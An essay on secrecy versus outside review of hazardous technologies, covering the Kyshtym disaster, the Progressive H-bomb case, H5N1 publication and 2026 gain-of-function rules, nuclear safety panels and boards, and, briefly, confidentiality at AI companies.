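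The Oak Ridge researchers came closest, placing the accident in roughly the right area but dating it a few months too late. They estimated the contaminated area at 1,000 square kilometres, close to the roughly 900 that Nikipelov reported for the trail. Akleyev's group gave a much larger figure of 23,000 square kilometres, presumably because they included more lightly contaminated land. Oak Ridge's strontium estimate was somewhat high for the trail itself. Soviet scientists later reported that strontium-90 made up 2 to 3 per cent of the release, or roughly 50,000 of the 2 million curies. Including the heavier debris around the tank brings the strontium total to about 500,000 curies, which is within the Oak Ridge range.

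Soran and Stillman were right about the Techa, which for years got less attention than the explosion, but wrong to treat it as a reason to doubt the explosion. Their mistake was understandable, because two separate releases had contaminated neighbouring areas and the Soviet government had admitted neither.

### What the CIA knew

Rumours reached the West within months. On 13 April 1958 a Danish newspaper reported a "catastrophic accident", which it connected with Soviet bomb tests, and in 1959 an Austrian paper described an accident at an atomic plant. The CIA heard similar stories. The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified files, quotes an agency report from May 1958 in which Soviet visitors to the Brussels Fair described an accidental atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk province and said that people all over the Soviet Union knew about it. Another source described a town closing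 shops that sold milk and meat.

The agency released a set of these reports in November 1977, after the Critical Mass Energy Project, an American group critical of nuclear power, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The reports date from 1958 onwards and differ about the date of the accident, its cause and the number of deaths. NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported the group's charge that the agency had hidden the accident for nearly twenty years. The agency had kept the reports to itself for most of that time, but they contain no explanation of why.

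Rabl (2012) argues in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* that informants and spy photographs had given the CIA a clear picture of the accident by 1960, and that the government withheld the documents to protect the new nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford. He may be right about the motive, at least in part. Officials may equally have wanted to protect their sources, or have thought the stories too muddled to publish. Without a document from those years recording their reasons, all of these explanations are guesses.

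*The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident*, a CIA memorandum dated 20 October 1978, does record a reason for the agency's silence. The agency's Nuclear Intelligence Panel had suggested publishing an unclassified account to correct exaggerated press stories. Officials advised the director against it because Americans were arguing fiercely about nuclear power and waste storage, and the agency might "get caught in the middle". This is good evidence that domestic politics kept the CIA quiet in 1978, when the accident was already public knowledge, but much weaker evidence about its motives in 1960.

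The memorandum also casts doubt on Rabl's clear picture. It accepted that an accident had happened but described it as a reactor accident, and called an explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event". Twenty-one years after the explosion, the CIA was more certain than Sir John Hill had been that an accident had taken place, but it was still wrong about the cause, which Medvedev had come closer to identifying through library research.

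American energy officials, who had more at stake, made the same mistake. Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wanted to know what the accident implied for American waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* contains the reply he received in January 1978 from Dale Myers, the under secretary of energy. Myers wrote that his department had known of the accident for some time before the CIA's reports came out. He saw no basis in them for blaming badly managed waste, and added that the department's safety analysts had been "unable to conceive of a credible accident" in which radioactive waste exploded. American visitors had meanwhile asked Soviet nuclear officials about the accident, showing them a *New York Times* article on it. Their host, L. M. Voronin, replied that he knew nothing about it and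 that his agency dealt only with peaceful power plants.

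## Weighing the risk of leaks against the errors reviewers find

Medvedev and the Oak Ridge ecologists had to infer from papers on fish and deer what they could have quickly read in Mayak's records. But some of those records could have helped another country make plutonium, and every extra person who reads a secret might leak it. Anyone deciding how many reviewers should have access has to weigh the mistakes they could find against the damage a leak could do.

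### The case for keeping designs secret

In March 1979 the US government asked Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, to stop the political magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The article's author, Howard Morland, was an anti-nuclear activist with no access to secret documents. Warren ruled against the magazine, although he knew of no earlier case of an American court restraining a publication in this way. His opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), is still one of the best arguments for keeping weapon designs secret.

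Warren worried that Morland's article could save a medium-sized country time by helping it "by-pass blind alleys", though he did not think it was a set of instructions, since the country would still need heavy industry and skilled scientists. Some 26 years after the first American hydrogen bomb, only five countries had one. To show how long experts can stay stuck, he described French physicists working on the idea of a chain reaction in the late 1930s. Their equation did not fully account for neutrons from one fission causing further fissions, which is the essence of a chain reaction, and according to Warren no nuclear physicist noticed the error for about a year.

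He also argued that wrongly silencing the magazine would be the lesser mistake, because a later court could correct it, whereas nobody could undo a nuclear war that the article had contributed to. He called this difference the "disparity of risk". The argument works even if disaster is unlikely, provided that the harm would be enormous and irreversible.

Secrecy can leave a programme's own people pursuing approaches that don't work, as Groves's rules did at Oak Ridge. Bravo's designers underestimated its yield by more than half, and no physicist outside the programme could check their calculations beforehand. Outsiders might have missed the error too.

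### A simple model

A little arithmetic shows how the two risks change as the group of reviewers grows. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that each of n reviewers has a probability p of finding a particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that somebody finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. But some flaws, like the gap in the French equation, may be invisible to everyone with the same training. If these make up a share b of all flaws, then:

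chance of finding a flaw = (1 − b) × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

If each reviewer also has a probability q of leaking the secret, then:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With p = 0.1, b = 0.3 and q = 0.002, the results are:

| Reviewers | Chance of finding a flaw | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 1% |
| 20 | 61% | 4% |
| 50 | 70% | 10% |
| 100 | 70% | 18% |

Going from 5 reviewers to 50 more than doubles the chance of finding a flaw, but makes a leak about ten times as likely. Beyond 50, extra reviewers keep raising the risk of a leak but find almost no additional flaws, because people with this training can never find more than 70 per cent of them.

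A few reviewers from a different background can therefore be more useful than a larger number of similar ones. Suppose that 30 per cent of flaws are invisible to physicists and 30 per cent to biologists, but only 10 per cent are invisible to both. Ten physicists and ten biologists would have a 70 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the same as fifty physicists, and the chance of a leak would be 4 per cent instead of 10. The argument over Mayak is a real example, since the ecologists at Oak Ridge came much closer to the truth than the weapons scientists at Los Alamos.

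The best number of reviewers also depends on how much harm a leak would do. On these figures, the best number of similar reviewers is about 35 if a leak would do as much harm as a missed flaw, and about 13 if it would do ten times as much. If a leak would do more than 35 times as much harm, even one reviewer does more harm than good. Warren's disparity of risk is an argument that hydrogen bombs belong in this last category.

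In the model, every reviewer sees everything, which exaggerates the risk of leaks. A doctor who sees only radiation readings from milk cannot leak the design of a bomb. The model also leaves out leaks by insiders. Fifty reviewers add little risk if thousands of employees already know a secret, and even less if a spy has already passed it on.

### Planted faults in software

Software engineers can test part of the model because they can plant faults in a document and count how many the reviewers find. In *N-Fold Inspection*, Martin and Tsai (1990) proposed having several independent teams inspect the same requirements document, which sets out what a program should do. Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992) then gave nine teams a document with a known number of planted faults. *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* reported that formal inspection found a small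 share of the faults and that repeating it with independent teams helped, and both results fit the formula.

They also found that some teams did better than others and that some kinds of fault were harder to find, whereas the model uses the same p throughout. This variation matters a lot with large groups. Suppose that half of the visible flaws are easy, with a 19 per cent chance that any one reviewer finds them, and the other half are hard, with a 1 per cent chance. The average is still 10 per cent, but fifty similar reviewers would now find only 49 per cent of all flaws instead of 70, because they would mostly find the same easy flaws again and again.

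Another experiment comes closer to testing the value of variety. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* reports on 48 computer science students who worked in three-person teams. Some reviewers used a checklist or their own judgement, while others each used a different method to search for particular kinds of fault. Teams whose members searched for different things found more faults. But the students had similar training, so the result is more direct evidence for dividing up the search than for mixing professions.

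There is no comparable way to measure q. The Manhattan Project investigated about 1,500 leak cases, or roughly one for every hundred people it employed at its peak, but most of the cases seem to have been accidental, and Groves's security forces never caught Fuchs.

### Facts that help both builders and reviewers

Since q matters less when reviewers see less, a programme can reduce the danger by choosing what to show them. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that true information, once it spreads, will cause harm or help somebody to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a bomb's blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a capable reader can work them out. The table roughly sorts some of the information from this history.

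| Information | Use to a builder | Use to a hazard reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact dimensions of a bomb's parts | High | Low, except for accidents in handling |
| Medical records of exposed people | Almost none | High |
| Fallout readings from towns and farms | Some, as a clue to the bomb's power | High |
| Uranium-237 in fallout | High, as a clue to the bomb's design | Low |
| Amount of uranium-235 that can start a chain reaction | High | High |
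| Mutations that help a flu virus spread | High | High |

The hard cases are facts that both a builder and a reviewer need.

The US government first separated public atomic information from secret information in August 1945, when the Army released an official account of the bomb project a few days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The account was written by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, and became known as the Smyth Report. The civilian scientists wanted citizens to have the facts, while the military wanted to limit what people could say. The report came with a warning that anyone who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties.

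Groves was willing to describe which methods of producing bomb material had worked, and roughly how, because he thought newspapers would soon make this obvious. He was stricter about details. Some critics at the time thought he should have guarded the methods more closely than the details, since a country that knew which methods worked would discover the details as it went along. In Bostrom's terms, they thought the ideas were more dangerous than the data.

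According to Fourmilab (2019), a personal website, Smyth left out the critical masses of uranium and plutonium. This would be sensible if the only readers were foreign bomb designers, but people who handle uranium, as at Oak Ridge, also need to know about critical masses. Publishing a safe limit well below the critical mass would protect workers and reveal less to bomb designers, although Feynman's objection to unexplained rules would still apply.

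In the first printing, Smyth mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. Poisoning occurs when some fission products absorb neutrons that the chain reaction needs. The censors later cut the sentence from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September, but it appeared word for word in the Russian translation. The American physicist Arnold Kramish, who compared the texts in 1948, concluded that a Soviet reader had gone through the report in great detail. The British edition had also kept the sentence. Knowing about the effect would have saved the builder of a plutonium reactor some trouble, but it also matters for safety, as the build-up of xenon at Chernobyl showed.

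It is hard to tell how much the Smyth Report helped the Soviet Union. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel considers it accurate and useful for teaching, but points out that other countries still had to fill in the details. The Soviet Union got the design of the Nagasaki bomb from Fuchs and another insider, Ted Hall.

### How Morland found the hydrogen bomb secret

*The Progressive*'s article was about the kind of information that Smyth had left out. Morland (2005) described how he had worked it out. In January 1978 he asked a physics seminar in Alabama whether anyone knew the secret of the hydrogen bomb, and a student from Oak Ridge gave him part of an answer. He then compared drawings in two encyclopedias, took unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made bomb components, and interviewed five prominent experts, none of whom both knew the secret and wanted to help. He found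 the answer that November, when a Manhattan Project veteran at Los Alamos looked at one of the encyclopedia drawings and remarked on what was missing.

The defence used this history to argue that there was no secret left to protect. In affidavits that the magazine reprinted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, defence experts said that the basic idea took up only eleven lines of the manuscript. They thought an independent panel might well conclude that competent scientists could work it out from public sources. Hans Bethe, whose article on the bomb the Atomic Energy Commission had censored in 1950, stated in evidence for the government that the public literature did not contain the concepts in Morland's manuscript.

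Warren considered appointing a panel of experts but decided that it would only add to the conflicting opinions. This was probably a mistake. He had to settle a technical question from written statements by experts the two sides had chosen, and a panel could at least have searched the public literature and reported what was there. Warren acknowledged that people with enough skill and persistence can discover secrets without seeing classified documents. The British physicist G. I. Taylor, for example, had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

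The trial also helped Morland correct his article. It named the wrong kind of radiation as the carrier of energy from the first stage of the bomb to the second, and it got several other details wrong. Morland learned from news coverage that his errors had become an important part of the case, so he started a list of corrections. An anonymous correspondent sent him a newspaper clipping with a better diagram. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons laboratory's report on an open shelf in the library at Los Alamos. After the case ended, Morland read censored court papers in which the two sides had discussed exactly which concepts the government wanted to protect.

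Even when information is already public, pointing out the important parts saves an adversary the work of finding them, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. A clumsy attempt at suppression can do the same. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* over Morland's article after another amateur, Chuck Hansen, circulated a letter with his own theory of the bomb. The magazine printed the original article in November 1979 and Morland's corrections a month later. If officials had ignored the article, it would probably have had fewer readers, and they would have got the uncorrected version.

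The Department of Energy was less aggressive in 2015, when the physicist Kenneth Ford published a history of the hydrogen bomb without making all the cuts the department wanted. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015), officials did not try to block the book. But a newspaper story about the dispute made the book a bestseller in its field.

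Warren's best point was that he could find "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details of the bomb to debate nuclear policy. People living near a weapons factory need to know what comes out of its chimneys, and they can judge that without knowing how a bomb's stages fit together. Morland thought the details mattered because he wanted to trace each component to the factory and company that made it.

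Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, gave a stronger example in a talk preserved by the public radio network MPR (1979). When residents of Hawaii asked about bunkers the Navy was building there, the Navy sent a classification expert to testify that national security prevented it from filing an environmental impact statement. A federal judge agreed. Knoll suspected that secrecy had become a convenient way for the government to avoid such questions. The residents were asking about a hazard to themselves, and they could have understood the answer without seeing a diagram of a hydrogen bomb.

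### The H5N1 papers

The Federation of American Scientists had urged both sides to settle the *Progressive* case out of court. In a brief that impressed Warren, it suggested that research on recombinant DNA might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, and also raise questions that the public badly needed to discuss. Something close to this happened in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both studies.

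That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts that advises the US government, recommended withholding key details. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, explains that the board feared somebody might use the data to make and release a dangerous virus. The advice was not binding, but *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back.

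The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further review and revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

Kawaoka thought the board's members had come to understand the public health value of the work. He told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that his group had been able to explain how few mutations in a key protein the viruses then circulating needed to spread between ferrets. Scientists who monitor bird flu could look for these mutations in samples from farms and markets, but someone who wanted to make the virus more contagious could use the same list. Cutting the list from the papers would have hindered both, unless officials found a way to send it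 privately to every laboratory that needed it.

Before reversing its decision, the board heard from additional influenza experts and saw unpublished epidemiological data and security information, according to the NIH statement reprinted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). Reviewers with different knowledge may have corrected the earlier judgement, but the manuscripts had also changed, so it is impossible to say how much the new advice mattered. Outsiders could not check the unpublished evidence. Six members who saw it still opposed publishing Fouchier's work, so even well-informed people disagreed about the risk.

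### Rules on virus research up to 2026

On the first day of the board's March meeting, the US government introduced a policy on research with both peaceful and harmful uses. It has since replaced its rules more than once. Under the latest version, the government more often decides whether an experiment should take place, before there are results to publish or withhold.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that makes, or could well make, a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways, such as by helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society. The policy replaced 2024 rules that relied mainly on lists of pathogens. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain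 International Projects* (2026), a legal summary, explains that officials can now apply the rules to any biological agent. Researchers and institutions that break them can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies had 120 days to write detailed guidance, which put the start in mid-November.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the policy and thinks it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Without such experiments, there is no list of mutations to leak, but nobody can look for those mutations in poultry either. The American Society for Microbiology objected more broadly in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, arguing that stopping several loosely defined kinds of research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

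Researchers can still get funding for work that only might count as dangerous gain-of-function, after a review of its risks and benefits. Mondaq describes the review body as an independent third party, but according to CIDRAP, the agencies that fund the research will set it up, and it will only make recommendations to them. The reviewers will be more separate from the agencies than when the Atomic Energy Commission judged its own fallout, but an agency that wants to support a project can still choose the reviewers or overrule them.

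The policy's effect depends largely on how officials interpret its definitions. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said it could be anything from too permissive to too restrictive (Reardon, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it would discourage infectious disease research in general. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor AI use in biology.

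### Bostrom and the critics of secrecy

The responses Bostrom discusses include accepting the risk, keeping secrets, and discovering less. He uses the term "enemy hazard" for the danger that information will strengthen an opponent. His military example is a country that spends heavily on new weapons, loses the designs to spies, and ends up fighting an enemy armed with them. If a country is already far ahead and can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, it may be safer to slow its weapons research.

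Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, though people sometimes cite the idea of information hazards as a reason for secrecy. He argues that the benefits of information may far outweigh its costs and that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. But he does not try to weigh the harms against the benefits overall, and he leaves open whether more knowledge is safer. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and he quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that for many insiders "access to classified information is the chief source of their power". Kantrowitz argued that a country would be militarily stronger if it adopted openness in peacetime, even if its rivals did not.

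In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok defended people's right to keep some things to themselves. But she thought that governments must justify their secrets, because secrecy protects powerful people from criticism and can damage their judgement. Officials who hear only from colleagues who share the secret may stop noticing bad reasoning.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a US senator who led a federal commission on government secrecy, made a similar argument in *Secrecy* (1998). He considered secrecy a form of regulation whose rules citizens cannot see, and thought government agencies hoard secrets because they are valuable in dealings with other agencies. One of his main examples concerned economics, not weapons design. American intelligence analysts had greatly overestimated the Soviet economy, and he believed open debate with outside economists could have corrected them.

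Bok and Moynihan were mostly concerned with decisions and estimates, which improve when more people can criticize them. Bostrom's clearest examples are things like the genome of a lethal virus, which does not become safer when more people read it. Their arguments therefore conflict much less than they seem to. Bok and Moynihan's applies to exposure records and safety estimates, and Bostrom's to most bomb dimensions. They would have disagreed more about the H5N1 mutations.

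The organization whose mistakes reviewers might find is usually the one that decides how harmful a leak would be. The Atomic Energy Commission counted lawsuits and bad publicity as harm when it classified the plutonium reports. An official who overstates the danger in this way can keep reviewers out entirely, as happens in the model when a leak is more than 35 times as bad as a missed flaw. Outsiders cannot check his estimate without seeing the secret. Bostrom noticed the opposite bias in scholars, who tend to think their own field deserves encouragement, and suggested that less prejudiced outsiders help decide which research to promote.

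## Cleared outside panels and safety boards

One way to check what officials claim about a secret is to give a few outsiders security clearances and let them read the documents. The United States has tried several versions of this since 1947, on very different terms.

| Reviewers | Who appoints them | What they may see | What they may publish | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safeguard Committee, 1947–53 | Atomic Energy Commission | Reactor plans the Commission sends them | Only what the Commission allows | Nobody |
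| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, under a 1957 law | The Commission, later its successor as regulator | Licence applications and safety studies | Reports on licence applications, minus secret passages | Nobody, but the reports join the licensing record |
| Drell panel, 1990 | Members of the House Armed Services Committee | What the panel thinks it needs, with the Energy Department's promise of help | Everything except a secret section on particular weapons | Nobody |
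| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, created in 1988 | The President, with the Senate's consent | Facilities, staff and information, by legal right | Recommendations and letters, minus secret passages | The Energy Secretary, in public |

### Teller's reactor committee

The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to build reactors, and it chose the members of the committee that would advise it on reactor safety. Edward Teller chaired the committee. He was the physicist who later challenged Medvedev to prove his story about the Urals. The committee met in private but was not compliant. Teller recalled that friends who were impatient for progress called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention.

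In 1950 the committee proposed a rule for how much empty land a reactor needed around it:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(heat output in kilowatts)

A reactor producing a million kilowatts of heat would need an exclusion radius of 10 miles, and a large modern reactor producing 3 million would need about 17. Builders later avoided such distances by putting reactors inside strong containment buildings. The committee also wanted experimental reactors kept far from cities, and in 1949 the Commission chose the Idaho desert for its testing station.

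The government could follow that advice fairly easily while it had plenty of desert land. In 1953 the Commission merged the group with another to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Three years later, the new committee reported that nobody knew enough to be sure that a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The Commission let construction go ahead and at first withheld the report. Congress responded in 1957 by giving the committee a legal basis and making its reports on licence applications public. Part of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though the cause was a loose metal plate that blocked the coolant, and little radioactivity escaped.

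### How the Drell panel got access

On 23 May 1990, Energy Department officials told a Senate committee that all American nuclear weapons were now safe. The directors of the three weapons laboratories contradicted them at the same hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). The directors wanted the Air Force to remove a short-range missile, the SRAM-A, from bombers on alert because its warhead might break open in a fire and scatter plutonium. The Washington Post had revealed the problem that morning. Energy Secretary James Watkins testified only in closed session. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney defended another suspect weapon, the W88 warhead on the Navy's Trident II missile. In June he took the SRAM-A off alert.

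That month, members of the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to review the arsenal. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel. The other two were John Foster, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes of Berkeley, who had advised the Reagan administration on strategic weapons. The committee let them decide what they needed to see. Watkins promised his department's full cooperation and named an official to help them.

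The House Armed Services Committee published the panel's report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, in December 1990. The panel put its findings on individual weapons in a separate section marked Secret and Restricted Data. The rest was public and covered the safety standards, the main hazards and the officials responsible for dealing with them.

### The hazards the panel described in public

A nuclear warhead contains ordinary explosive around a plutonium core. If an accident sets off the explosive, it can scatter the plutonium as fine dust or, at worst, start a nuclear explosion. The panel estimated that scattered plutonium could contaminate about 100 square kilometres and cost at least half a billion dollars to clean up, while a fire would contaminate about one square kilometre. The laboratories had developed an explosive that is very hard to set off by accident, but only a quarter of the stockpile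 had it.

Stray electricity could also arm a weapon. In 1972 engineers at Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, designed a system with two special switches, both of which have to close before the warhead can arm. Tests suggested that each would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Officials had set this limit for accidents in 1968. But one fierce fire might damage both switches, so the engineers added a part that the warhead needs to detonate and that heat would destroy before the switches. By 1990 just over half the stockpile had the system. The SRAM-A did not, although specialists had been warning about that missile since 1974.

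The Trident II carried up to eight W88 warheads in a ring around its third-stage motor, which burned a propellant that could detonate. The Navy loaded the missiles into submarines with the warheads already attached. In an accident during loading, the motor might explode and its fragments might set off the explosive in the warheads. In 1983 officials had rejected a safer explosive because using it would have meant giving up about a tenth of the missile's range, one of the eight warheads or some explosive power. A safer propellant would have reduced the range by less than 4 per cent. The panel wrote that nobody yet had the data to judge the W88's safety credibly, and wanted a review before the government built many more.

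The laboratories had also begun to simulate accidents in three dimensions, and the new calculations showed that some warheads were more likely to explode accidentally than their designers had believed. The panel did not publicly identify these warheads. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, von Hippel pointed out that Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who wrote a separate assessment for other members of Congress, had indicated that the problem was with nuclear artillery shells. Newspapers had already named one of the shells in May, so the panel's omission hid little from attentive readers.

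### What changed after 1990

The government followed some of the panel's advice, mostly where it was cheap. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello, 1995), written for a group critical of the weapons laboratories, reports that the Navy stopped loading Trident missiles with their warheads attached. Drell said this removed the worry about an explosion at the dock. In September 1991 President Bush took all strategic bombers off alert, and arms control agreements retired many of the older weapons. These last two changes probably owed more to the end of the Cold War than to the panel.

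Officials refused to redesign the W88. John Deutch of the Defense Department told a House panel in 1993 that fitting the safer explosive would cost more than $3 billion and was not worth it. Drell himself later argued, with the Sandia engineer Robert Peurifoy, against changing the nuclear parts of warheads that nobody would be able to test.

The panel had uncovered few hazards that insiders did not already know about. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) lists Sandia's 1974 challenge to the safety of weapons on alert aircraft. An earlier presidential task group had found that engineers knew in 1973 how to make the stockpile safer, but that nobody began modifying the weapons until 1984. The panel was more interested in why the warnings had not led to action. The armed service that would use a weapon always chaired the two main committees reviewing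 its safety, and most committee members were officers or civilians who reported to that service. A one-star admiral chaired a newer safety committee that included two-star members, so pressing a concern could have damaged his career.

The panel therefore proposed "red teams" to look for flaws in every weapon. These teams would include nobody from the weapon's design team and would have direct access to senior officials if the two sides could not agree. Los Alamos would lead the review of Livermore's designs, and vice versa. The panel also wanted designers to have to show that a weapon was safe, whereas in disputes over the SRAM-A it had in effect been up to critics to show that the weapon was dangerous.

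### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Drell's panel disbanded after finishing its work. Congress had created a permanent body for the weapons plants, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, in September 1988, after growing concern about how well the Energy Department was protecting workers and neighbours. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), an Energy Department presentation, gives the board's legal mission as advising the Energy Secretary, who is both "operator and regulator" of the plants. The Atomic Energy Commission had also combined these two roles.

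The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) says it has five seats for civilian experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three members may belong to one party. It cannot order a plant to close. The Energy Department does not have to follow the Board's recommendations, according to the Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, but the Secretary of Energy must answer them publicly and produce a plan to carry out any he accepts. The Board reports to Congress every six months on any written request for information that the Secretary has denied.

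In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which narrowed what the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could review. It defined "public health and safety" as the safety of people beyond a site's boundaries, which left out the workers inside. It also excluded many lower-hazard facilities, though the Board objected that the law let it, not the department, decide what needed oversight. The Energy Communities Alliance's *Nuclear safety board holds hearing with DOE on role of oversight* also lists new limits on draft documents.

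At a hearing covered by Defense Daily, Board member Jessie Hill Roberson complained that the order prevented formal recommendations on worker safety. Matthew Moury of the Energy Department replied that she had other ways to raise concerns. She did, but Board members pointed out that the public might never hear about concerns they raised informally.

All the Board's members, from both parties, opposed the order. The Energy Communities Alliance's *Bipartisan DNFSB calls on DOE, Congress for additional hearings and collaboration* (2018) describes how they wrote to the Secretary and four congressional committees that September. House appropriators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, to study the order's effects. Congress then strengthened the Board's right of access in the defence authorization law for 2020, and the department replaced the order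 in June 2020. Getting it replaced took two years, even though the Board had the law and both parties on its side. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that the original order had restricted access in ways the law did not allow. Some concerns remained after the revision, and GAO recommended a written agreement between the Board and the department.

### One member left

The Board needs three members for a quorum and lost it in early 2025, when Joyce Connery retired. Thomas Summers, one of the two remaining members, left when his term ended on 18 October. The 2020 law let most members serve past their terms only to preserve a quorum, which the Board had already lost. His departure left only Patricia Lee, whose term runs to October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025).

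The Spokesman-Review reported that autumn that, under the rules, the Board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum. It could still give advice, but the Secretary would not have to respond. Before he left, Summers gave senior staff the authority to demand reports from the department. The staff have kept working, and *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) mentions their continuing review of the plutonium facility at Los Alamos.

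Congress had required the Board to report any refusals to give it information. On 6 January 2026, Lee (2026) reported that the Secretary had not formally denied the Board any information in the previous six months, but that his department had failed to answer some requests. For five months the Board's staff had tried to discuss fire protection at PULSE, an underground laboratory for nuclear weapons experiments. Officials were considering exempting the laboratory from rules on sprinklers and workers' safety, although their own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The officials conditionally approved the exemption while the Board was still waiting for a response.

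Her letter also describes some cooperation. The Board was worried that an earthquake at Hanford could make liquid radioactive waste in an evaporator explode. The department briefed the Board in September 2025, but a written report due that month had still not arrived in January.

### Reviewers from the same small community

Most people who know enough to review a warhead learned it by working on warheads. The historian Peter Westwick has described how American national laboratories responded to secrecy by creating classified versions of scientific journals, conferences and peer review. Scientists could then criticize one another's secret work, but their critics had the same employers and clearances, and often the same assumptions about what the country needed.

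Foster, for example, had run a weapons laboratory before he served on the Drell panel, and in 2002 he chaired another panel on the stockpile. Its members included Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director who had doubted Medvedev. Agnew, Foster and colleagues (2002) criticized the government for a "disturbing gap" between its stockpile policy and its actions. But they were asking it to do more for the weapons programme, which is an easier criticism for a former laboratory director to make.

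The Drell panel had a similar weakness. It took the continued existence of nuclear forces as given and called for research on new, safer warheads, which the laboratories would design. Mello calculated that carrying out its recommendations in full would have required dozens of nuclear tests and tens of billions of dollars. Kidder, who worked at a weapons laboratory, doubted the benefits of completely new designs and worried about their effect on arms control. He and the panel largely agreed about the hazards. Von Hippel attributes much of their disagreement to their instructions, since Congress had asked the panel about safety and Kidder about the need for testing. Kidder's sponsors supported a test ban. When all the reviewers come from one community, it may therefore partly help to have politicians with opposing aims appoint separate reviewers.

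The best defence of cleared reviewers is that they see evidence no outsider can. Britain's power to approve the Australian safety committee's members did less damage than its refusal to show them the weapons. Drell and his colleagues could read the new accident calculations and the old warnings, while von Hippel, an expert physicist, had to work from what he called hints in the public text. Mello could write what he liked, but his conclusion that the W88 was safe enough rested largely on testimony from the officials responsible for it. The Drell panel's detailed analysis of the W88's missile was in the secret section of its report, so readers could not tell whether the Navy had answered it. Redactions could leave readers of an AI evaluator's report with the same problem.

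## What AI companies keep confidential, and from whom

Frontier AI companies protect their secrets through trade-secret law, employment contracts and computer security, and they can publish most of what they know whenever they like. The Atomic Energy Act made nuclear weapons data secret from the moment it existed, but no law does this for AI research. Companies guard a model's weights most closely. These are the billions of numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Companies also withhold designs, training data, test results and records of incidents, though not always from the same people.

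### Colleagues and other scientists

AI companies keep some information even from their own employees. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was restricting access project by project under a policy called "information tenting". During work on o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, employees had to check that a colleague was inside the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared offices. OpenAI tightened security again after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. It suspected DeepSeek of distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another.

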